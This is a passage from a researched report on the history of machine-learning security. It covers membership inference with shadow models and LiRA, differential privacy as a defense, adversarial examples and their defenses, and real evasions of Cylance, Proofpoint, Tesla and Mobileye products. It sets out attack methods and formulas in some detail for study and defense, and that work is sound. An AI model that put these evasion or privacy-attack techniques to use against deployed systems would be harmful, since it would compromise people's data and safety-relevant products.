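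The solution was to build imitations, called shadow models, whose training data the attacker does know:

1. The attacker collects or invents records that resemble the target's training data.
2. They train several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the same online service that built the target.
3. They query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
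4. They train an attack model to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
5. They enter the person's record into the target model and give its output to the attack model, which predicts whether the record was in the training data.

These figures for models trained by Google's service show how widely the results varied. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would give 50% precision (the share of "in" verdicts that are right).

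| What the model predicts | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping style, 100 types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Shopping style, 2 types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Type of visitor to places in Bangkok, 30 types | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Main procedure in a Texas hospital stay, 100 types | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Income above $50,000, yes or no | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

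The attack worked best where the model was much more accurate on its training data than on new data, a problem called overfitting. Overfitting wasn't the only cause, since one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. The attack also worked when the attacker replaced real shopping records with ones invented by querying the Google model. Precision was still 89.6%, though the attack now found only about half of the members. Inventing the 30,000 records took about 4.7 million queries, an average of 156 each.

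Hiding most of the model's output gave only partial protection. In a separate test on a shopping model, the attack's accuracy was 92% when the model returned all its probabilities and 66% when it returned only the most likely type. Regularization, a standard way to reduce overfitting, worked better. A moderate amount cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and improved the model's accuracy from 66% to 72%. A larger amount reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing but made the model less accurate than it was without regularization. Developers were already using regularization to improve their models, so some protection was in place before the attack existed.

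*ML-Leaks* (2018) made the attack easier to carry out by using one shadow model instead of several and by not requiring the attacker to know the target model's structure.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose an attacker has the medical details of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were patients at a clinic that trained a model on their records. An attack that flags 60% of the patients and 10% of everyone else makes 60 correct identifications and 990 false ones. An attack that flags only 8% of the patients and 0.1% of everyone else makes 8 correct identifications and about 10 false ones. The second attack misses nearly all the patients, but it is a far greater threat to the few it identifies because nearly half of the people it flags were patients.

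*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that overall accuracy is the wrong way to measure these attacks. It proposed reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack catches) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). Its example was a simple attack that treats a record as a member if the model's error on it is low. The attack's overall accuracy on an image classifier was 60%, but of the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were, slightly worse than a coin toss.

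That attack fails because some images are easy. A model may classify a typical photo of a truck with great confidence whether or not the photo was in its training data. The paper's likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, therefore judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it, and notes each model's confidence p in the correct answer. Rescaling p as log(p ÷ (1 − p)) makes both sets of numbers roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence:

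likelihood ratio = P(target's confidence | record was in) ÷ P(target's confidence | record was out)

If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate. The table compares LiRA with two older attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small images with 10 and 100 categories.

| Attack | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
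|---|---|---|---|
| Simple error threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA's overall accuracy is only about four points higher than that of the older shadow-model attack, but it identifies 28 times as many members at the strict false-positive threshold. These results required 256 shadow models, which take a lot of computation to train. Researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates when the attacker sees only outputs, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

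The 2021 paper has six authors. All of them listed Google as an affiliation, and one also listed the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The paper still counts as academic in this report because it studies models in general.

### A defense older than the attack

Shokri and colleagues pointed out that one known method would stop their attack by construction. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues had defined it in 2006, two years before the DNA paper and ten before the attack on models. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the output of a calculation would be almost as likely if any one person's record had been missing. For every set S of possible outputs:

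P(output in S | record included) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | record left out) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. A calculation meets the guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the result and then adding random noise.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to say "this person was in the data". If the person was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If they weren't, it is the false-positive rate. So for any attack, however clever:

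true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The next table works out the limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ small enough to ignore.

| ε | e^ε | Most members any attack can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

Applying the same guarantee to non-members gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it only rules out attacks that identify more than 99.97% of members. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may identify far fewer members. An ε of 8 therefore leaves open whether a model leaks.

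### Where companies and governments used it

Differential privacy reached the public quickly, but at first it protected statistics rather than trained models. The US Census Bureau used a version of it in 2008 for an online map of commuting patterns. In 2014 Google described RAPPOR, a system that collected statistics from users of its Chrome browser, and Apple introduced its own system for iPhones in 2016. In both, the user's device adds noise before it sends anything. The principle goes back to a survey technique for embarrassing questions. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A single answer is only weak evidence about the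 person who gave it, but the surveyor can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

The strength of protection varied widely. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's system on Mac computers and found that it allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61 for the population tables that states use to draw voting districts. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, neither figure usefully limits an attack's true-positive rate. The Census Bureau was also concerned with a different attack, the reconstruction of individual records from published tables. Its own staff had done this with the 2010 census, so the finding came from a government agency's red team.

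For neural networks, the defense again came before the attack. In July 2016, three months before the paper by Shokri and colleagues, Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published a practical way to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, the procedure caps how far any single example can move the model and adds noise to the combined change. In February 2022 Google announced that it had used a related method to train a model that predicts the next word for Spanish-language users of Gboard, its phone keyboard. This method limits the influence of each user rather than each example, so it also protects someone who typed the same private phrase many times. If the Gboard model was the first neural network trained with differential privacy in a product, the class lag from the 2016 attack was at most five years and four months.

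The attack itself reached practice sooner, as a testing tool. Shokri and colleagues had suggested that developers use it to check for leaks, and three years and eight months later, in June 2020, Google added membership inference tests to TensorFlow Privacy, its free software library for private training. By the end of 2021, libraries of this kind were the basis for most privacy testing of models in production, according to Carlini and colleagues. They also found that most published attacks missed the most exposed records, so a model could pass such a test and still put a few people's privacy at risk.

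European regulators gave companies another reason to run these tests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy authorities, issued an opinion on when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Data-protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. The board said that authorities must decide case by case, and that the chance of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant. The opinion lists tests of resistance to membership inference as relevant evidence, but it doesn't require differential privacy or set a maximum ε.

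### Does the attack work on large language models?

Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained on about 10,000 records, in some cases with up to 200 passes over the data. Developers of large language models use far more text and usually make only a few passes over it, so each document has less effect on the model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason attacks are weaker on such models.

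In October 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues reported some success at detecting whether a passage was in a language model's training data. But their test compared old Wikipedia articles, which the models had probably trained on, with articles about events from 2023 onward, so an attack could score well by picking out the passages about recent events. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the attacks it tested barely beat guessing in most settings, and attributed apparent successes elsewhere to such differences between passages in the training data and those outside it. In June 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on several popular tests with simple classifiers that did not use the language model.

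Another objection is that the attack can't serve as proof, for example in court when an author claims that a company used a book without permission. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024), Jie Zhang and colleagues argued that such a proof needs a known false-positive rate. Measuring that rate requires knowing how the model would behave if its developer had left the book out, and retraining a huge model to find out is impractical. One of their alternatives is to plant a randomly chosen marker in a text before publishing it, then compare the model's response to that marker with its response to markers that could have been chosen but weren't.

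Most of these negative results came from attacks that needed little computation. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Because it is an average, of the kind Carlini and colleagues warned about, a few records could be easy to identify even when the AUC is modest. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and LiRA requires training many copies of a model, which very few attackers could afford to do with a leading one.

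Newer papers haven't settled the dispute. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the text a model produces. The attack gives the model the start of a passage and measures how closely the continuations match the original. But *Pop Quiz Attack* (May 2026) still described membership signals in large language models as difficult to isolate. Some researchers now test whether a whole collection of documents was in the training data, adding up many faint signals much as Homer and colleagues did with DNA. On present evidence, an outsider usually can't tell whether one ordinary document was in a large model's training data. That doesn't apply to text that a model has memorized and can repeat word for word.

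No developer of a leading language model is known to have trained it with differential privacy from the start. The main public example of such training is VaultGemma, a much smaller Google model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly available language model trained this way. The paper also warns against using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, which takes less computation but leaves the original training data exposed.

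VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2, so at a 0.1% false-positive rate no attack can catch more than about 0.74% of members. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a private fact that appears in many documents has weaker protection. Private training also made the model less capable, and Google compared its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. This loss of capability probably explains much of why the makers of leading models haven't trained theirs this way.

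## 2013 to 2018: adversarial examples become a research subject

With adversarial examples, the attack came before any defense, whereas membership inference had a defense with a mathematical guarantee years before anyone tried the attack on a learned model. In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small to see could make image-recognition networks give the wrong answer. The best defense on the standard test still fails on about a quarter of the images.

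### Invisible changes to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted in December 2013. Three of the seven authors worked at Google. The other four were at New York University and the University of Montreal, and one of them also worked at Facebook. The finding counts as academic because it concerned neural networks in general.

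They weren't trying to break anything. As Biggio and Roli tell it, they wanted to see what a network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected to see a different background or a reshaped object. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimize ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l

Here f gives the network's label for an image, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. The exact answer is too hard to compute for a large network, so the researchers approximated it by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error.

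The method worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, one of the networks tested, had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. After changes averaging about 0.65% of the brightness range, it labeled a series of unrelated photos "ostrich", though the photos looked the same as before.

This was surprising because researchers had assumed that a network that does well on new images would classify nearly identical images the same way. Tests with random noise seemed to confirm this. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

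The changes sometimes fooled other networks too. The researchers split a collection of digits in half and trained a network on each half. They then computed changes that fooled the first network and enlarged them somewhat. The enlarged changes made the second network misclassify 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, the figure was only 5.9%.

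### Who was first?

Three months earlier, in September 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a European conference. They worked at universities in Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen and were trying to get malicious PDF files past a detector.

Two of them, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, had published such a detector earlier that year. Their most aggressive evasion attempt worked on 50% of malicious files when the detector used a linear model, but on only 0.025% when it used a nonlinear one. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. Biggio's group thought the attack might have been unsuited to that kind of model, and used the gradient to choose the changes instead.

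The detector counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attack could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. A linear support vector machine almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The attack could also defeat nonlinear ones, but it needed more additions. Neural networks looked much more robust at first, because the gradient was almost zero for most malicious files and gave the attack no direction. The attack did much better once the researchers added a term that pulled each file toward known legitimate ones. An attacker who couldn't see inside the detector did nearly as well by training an imitation on 100 files that the detector had labeled.

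The same paper shows a handwritten 3 that a model reads as a 7. The changes are easy to see.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Presented or posted | September 2013 | December 2013 |
| Aim | Test the security of malware detectors | Understand what image networks learn |
| Models | Support vector machines and small neural networks | Small networks and large image networks such as AlexNet |
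| Changes sought | Those that cause the most confident error within a limit | The smallest that cause any error |
| Transfer shown | To the same type of model trained on other data | To networks with a different structure or separate training data |
| Training on attacks | Suggested | Tried on a small digit network |

Biggio and Roli deny that the field began with Szegedy and colleagues. They call the two papers a "parallel discovery" and say that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered other known ideas, including imitation models and attacks that take many steps. Szegedy and colleagues' reference list partly supports this complaint, since it omits the September 2013 paper and all the earlier work on spam filters. But Biggio and Roli overstate one point. They say the September paper had the first adversarial digits against nonlinear models, but the paper describes that test as using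 a linear model, and its nonlinear results are for PDF files.

The argument for crediting Szegedy and colleagues is that they found something different. It is unsurprising that a spam filter fails when a spammer adds fifty words, but when an invisible change to an image of a school bus makes a network label it an ostrich, this suggests that the network doesn't recognize buses the way people do. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credited the discovery to the December paper alone, which Goodfellow and Szegedy had co-written. By 2018, some researchers routinely cited both.

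It is probably fairest to credit Biggio and colleagues with the first gradient attack on neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery that imperceptible changes fool large image networks. Biggio's group waited until August 2017 to post its paper on the preprint server that machine-learning researchers use, and the delay may have reduced the recognition it received. Which paper is taken as the starting point hardly affects the lag before findings reached practice, because the two appeared only three months apart and the lag lasted years. Starting from the 2004 work on spam filters would add nine years.

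### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors, by then all at Google, argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had at first suspected that the cause was the networks' highly nonlinear behavior.

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the model labels an image "cat" if the total is above zero. A photo of a cat has a total of 2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each one by at most 0.01, which nobody would notice. The attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others, so each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

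| Size of the photo | Total after the attack | Typical effect of random changes of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 pixels | 2 − 1 = 1, still "cat" | 0.01 |
| 200 × 200 pixels | 2 − 4 = −2, wrong | 0.02 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 2 − 100 = −98, wrong | 0.1 |

If ε is the limit on each pixel's change, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the same model can withstand noise.

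A neural network isn't linear, but it may be close to linear for small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the gradient as if it were the list of weights. This is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the error of a model with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error.

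The method needs only one gradient calculation per image. On digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On a photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network. That is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. These results fit the linear explanation, though they don't rule out others.

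### Iterated attacks and printed objects

One large step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image is only a good guide nearby. An iterated attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio described this version in 2016. In 2013, Biggio's group had already used repeated steps with a limit on the total change.

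Adversarial examples transferred further than the first experiments had shown. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that, when added to most natural images, makes a network misclassify them. The pattern also works on other networks, so an attacker could compute it once, on their own model, and reuse it.

These attacks assumed that the attacker could give the model an exact digital file. Kurakin and his co-authors printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and some still fooled the classifier. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames, and Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on stop signs.

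Physical attacks are harder because the distance, angle and light keep changing. In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues published one solution, which is to average the gradient over many simulated views and look for a change that works on most of them. Physical tests made the threat look more realistic, but they didn't always involve a deployed product. The researchers who put stickers on stop signs, for example, had trained the sign classifiers themselves.

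### Adversarial training

Training on adversarial examples, the most durable defense, dates back to the first papers. Szegedy and colleagues mixed them into the training data of a small digit network, mainly to improve its accuracy on unmodified digits. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with their faster attack and cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. But they had trained and tested the network on a one-step attack, so the result was little evidence of how it would do against a stronger one.

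In June 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT posted a version that trained on iterated attacks. They stated the goal as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: the average, over training images, of [ the maximum, over all changes δ with every pixel within ±ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker must find the most damaging allowed change to each image, and in the outer part, the defender must find parameters that keep the error low even after that change. Training alternates between the two by attacking a batch of images, adjusting the model to classify the attacked versions correctly, and repeating with fresh attacks on the new model. If each attack takes seven steps, training requires about eight times as much computation as usual.

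Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as minimizing the worst-case error. The later version did better largely because its inner attack came closer to finding the true worst case. It still doesn't guarantee robustness, since the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. For example, a network trained on small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few.

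### Nine defenses at one conference

Many researchers looked for defenses that needed less computation. A 2016 defense called distillation trained a second network on the outputs of a first, which left attackers with almost no gradient to follow. Within about a year, two groups had broken it in different ways. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, also got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

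The International Conference on Learning Representations then accepted a new batch of defenses for its 2018 meeting. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but had no mathematical proof. They circumvented six completely and one partly, and posted the results in February, before the conference opened.

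For four of the seven, they give figures for both the original test and their own:

| Idea behind the defense | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encode brightness in coarse steps, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Redraw the image with a model of what normal images look like | 46% | 9% |
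| Clean the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches of other images | Over 60% | 0% |

The tests used different image collections, so figures can be compared only within a row. The coarse encoding in the first row was meant to break up the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The same adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so the encoding made the results worse.

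All seven had the same weakness, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. The defenses made the gradient useless by adding randomness, steps with no defined slope, or very long chains of calculation. Standard attacks then failed, which made the defenses look effective, but attacks that estimated the gradient in another way could still find adversarial examples. Against the random defenses, these attacks averaged over many random choices, the same idea that had worked for physical objects.

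Some of the original papers contained warning signs. The model in the first row kept 80% accuracy against an attacker who could see inside it, but only 67% against examples made on a different model. Knowing more about a model should never make an attacker weaker, so the attack with inside access evidently failed for technical reasons. The two defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training, one of them by Madry and colleagues.

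### A higher standard of evidence

A defense fails if even one attack works against it. Athalye and colleagues concluded that testing a defense against existing attacks was not enough. They asked researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to make claims that others can check, to release code and trained models, and to test their own defense with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically to break it.

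The episode gave companies a reason to wait before adopting a defense. Defenses usually required more computing time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and passing peer review had just turned out to be weak evidence that a defense would last. A product team that picked one of the nine at random would have had a seven in nine chance of choosing one that failed within months. This is an inference from incentives, not a record of what any company decided.

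Eykholt, who had led the stop-sign study, later argued that the new standard also caused delays. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wrote that reviewers had become so suspicious that a defense had to be almost perfect to get published. Researchers also judged models in isolation from the systems around them. All 31 evasion defenses in IBM's open-source toolbox either changed the model or filtered its inputs. Real systems can also limit access and watch for suspicious queries, and Eykholt and colleagues found that current attacks were easy to notice while the attacker was still probing.

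The disagreement is mainly about what a defense is for. If anyone can download a model, an attacker can probe it in private for as long as they like, and Athalye and colleagues' standard seems right. If the model can only be used through a company's login, slowing an attacker down may help a lot, and a test that ignores this will reject useful defenses. Monitoring helps less against transfer attacks, because the attacker can do most of the work on their own copy.

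### Robust accuracy in 2026

The standard image benchmark is CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3%, for each pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same set of four attacks on every model and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. In April 2026 it showed these results:

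| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, presented in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best overall, presented in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. In an October 2025 keynote, Biggio summed up the field as "still small progress after 20+ years", partly because reliable testing is difficult. That seems harsh for this benchmark, where robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, though the gains have slowed.

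Some reported figures are higher. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but a stronger attack has since reduced that to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still lists it first with the original figure. In September 2026 Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported 76.63% for a network that needs no adversarial training. They used a different version of the test because their network has random internal states, and they caution that the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. Randomness was also one of the features that misled testers in 2018, although their test averages over it.

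Defended models still lose accuracy on unaltered images, and Bunzel measured the loss for 186 of them. On CIFAR-10, the 98 models tested at this limit were on average 12 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or similar design. Bunzel argues that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as insurance, but that a loss of 10 could make a model unusable. The loss is larger on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Its ten most robust models average 78% on unaltered images, 13 points below the best undefended model, even though that test allows only half as much change to each pixel.

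## 2019 to 2026: why few defenses against adversarial examples were deployed

A company has little reason to give up accuracy for robustness unless it expects someone to attack its product with adversarial examples. In 2019 and 2020, security researchers showed that such attacks worked on a malware detector, a spam filter and the driver-assistance systems in cars. One vendor changed its model within days, but the others mostly said they relied on the driver or on other defenses.

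### Attacks on real products

The antivirus product CylancePROTECT uses a neural network to judge whether a program is malicious. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, the chief executive and finance chief of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber, found that the network relied heavily on the readable text inside a file and was strongly biased toward one game. They adapted the good-word attack on spam filters by attaching selected text to malicious programs, which still ran as before.

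The attack worked on all ten of the top malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week in total. Ashkenazy and Zini published on July 18, 2019 without warning Cylance, because they didn't consider the problem a software vulnerability.

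By July 21, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) had fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised new software for customers' computers within days. It disputed that the bypass was "universal", saying it succeeded 50% of the time in internal tests. The company made it harder to tamper with the features its model reads, removed the most vulnerable ones, and trained the model to detect when a few features counted for too much.

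In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, a US-sponsored body that coordinates vulnerability reports, judged that the patch would stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it expected the remaining features to leave attackers many ways to evade detection. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, and advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

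Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked a spam filter, Proofpoint Email Protection, by copying it. The filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, so anyone who collected enough scored messages could train an imitation and study it to learn what kind of email got a good score. Biggio's group had used the same approach on PDF detectors in 2013. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) released the code from their talk at the DerbyCon hacker conference. They worked at Silent Break Security, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*.

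The code repository dates from September 9, 2019, according to ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding*. NIST published the official record, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), almost seven months later, on March 30, 2020. The Cylance flaw is similar but has no CVE number, so a count of CVEs would miss it.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a second spam engine, which adapts to each recipient. It announced no change to the copied model, but advised customers to block messages to nonexistent addresses, since the resulting bounce messages could carry scores back to an attacker. It also told customers they could remove the scores from headers. More than a decade earlier, Graham-Cumming had recommended giving spammers no feedback.

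### Stickers, tape and the driver

On March 29, 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes two attacks on the vision software in Tesla's Autopilot. Stickers on the road made a car steer into the oncoming lane, and an adversarial image turned on the windshield wipers.

Tesla replied that the researchers had shown the wiper image on a television directly in front of the windshield, which no driver would encounter. On the stickers, it said a driver could always take over using the steering wheel or brakes. Tesla also said the report did not qualify for its bug bounty, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

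The same report described an ordinary software attack that let the team steer a Tesla with a game controller. Tesla said it had already fixed the main flaw behind that attack with security updates in 2017 and 2018. By contrast, it treated the vision failures as unrealistic situations that a driver could handle.

The security company McAfee reached a similar impasse with speed-limit signs. Its researchers reproduced published attacks on stop signs, then computed stickers that fooled their own sign classifier. The stickers also fooled the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working. A two-inch piece of black tape across the middle of the "3" was enough to make the camera read 35 miles per hour as 85. In a test drive, the cruise control accelerated toward 85 until the driver braked.

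McAfee reported its findings to Tesla on September 27, 2019 and to Mobileye on October 3. When it published them on February 19, 2020, 145 days after it told Tesla, neither company had announced a plan to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases, and one was not fooled in McAfee's very limited testing. More than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye cameras then, and McAfee expected the newest version to take years to become widespread.

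Mobileye's public reply is in Beene (2020), *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. The company said that the tape could fool a human driver too, that the camera was designed to assist a driver, and that self-driving cars would check the camera's readings against other data, such as maps. Mobileye also objected after a team at Ben-Gurion University projected fake road signs, some for only a tenth of a second. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye executives did not accept that this was "spoofing", which they defined by what a person could be expected to notice.

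| Product | Finder | Made public | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Tencent Keen Security Lab | March 29, 2019 | No fix announced for the vision failures |
| CylancePROTECT | Ashkenazy and Zini, Skylight Cyber | July 18, 2019 | Changed the model and its inputs, starting within three days |
| Proofpoint Email Protection | Pearce and Landers, Silent Break Security | September 2019 | Advised customers to change settings |
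| Mobileye camera in 2016 Teslas | McAfee | February 19, 2020 | No plan for existing cameras; newer ones not fooled in a brief test |

All four finders in the table count as independent hackers, though Tencent and McAfee are large companies. The table also doesn't show that McAfee's work drew on academic research.

### What practitioners thought

A few surveys suggest that these vendors' priorities were common. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) summarized five studies from 2020 to 2022. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020. Most participants didn't know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning, and their main worry was poisoning rather than adversarial examples. In a survey by Boenisch and colleagues a year later, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models.

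Sun and colleagues (2021) found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they studied had no protection for their models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers and concluded that most did not understand adversarial machine learning well enough to secure a working system, although a third felt insecure about such attacks. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures that year, the typical reaction was "Why do so?"

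These answers could mean that developers didn't know about the threat, or that they knew and had more urgent problems. The first explanation fits Boenisch's respondents better, and the second fits the security company Sophos. In July 2022, its head of AI, Konstantin Berlin, publicly asked why Sophos should give priority to adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already got past detectors. He added that computing the altered file took a criminal few resources compared with building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognizable pattern.

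Training and better tools might help developers who have never heard of the attack adopt defenses sooner, but they wouldn't change Berlin's calculation. Only evidence of real attacks or a much cheaper defense would do that.

### Facebook's four layers

Six researchers from two universities and three companies, including Meta, looked for such evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to the paper's website, the idea grew out of discussions at a seminar in July 2022. They posted the paper that December and presented it in February 2023.

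Their first case was Facebook's defense against spam. Research papers usually imagine one classifier that looks at a post, blocks or allows it, and shows the attacker the result. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts. It can stop an attacker who wants to send thousands of test posts in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether whoever is posting got permission legitimately or is using, for example, a fake or stolen account.
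3. The activity layer looks for unusual behavior, such as posting too fast or interacting with other accounts in ways that ordinary users don't.
4. The application layer examines the content itself. It includes the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack.

A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed to post less often. A separate component then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait.

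This design makes many published attacks impractical. For example, a spammer who tried Lowd and Meek's search on Facebook would have to get thousands of test messages past the automation layer.

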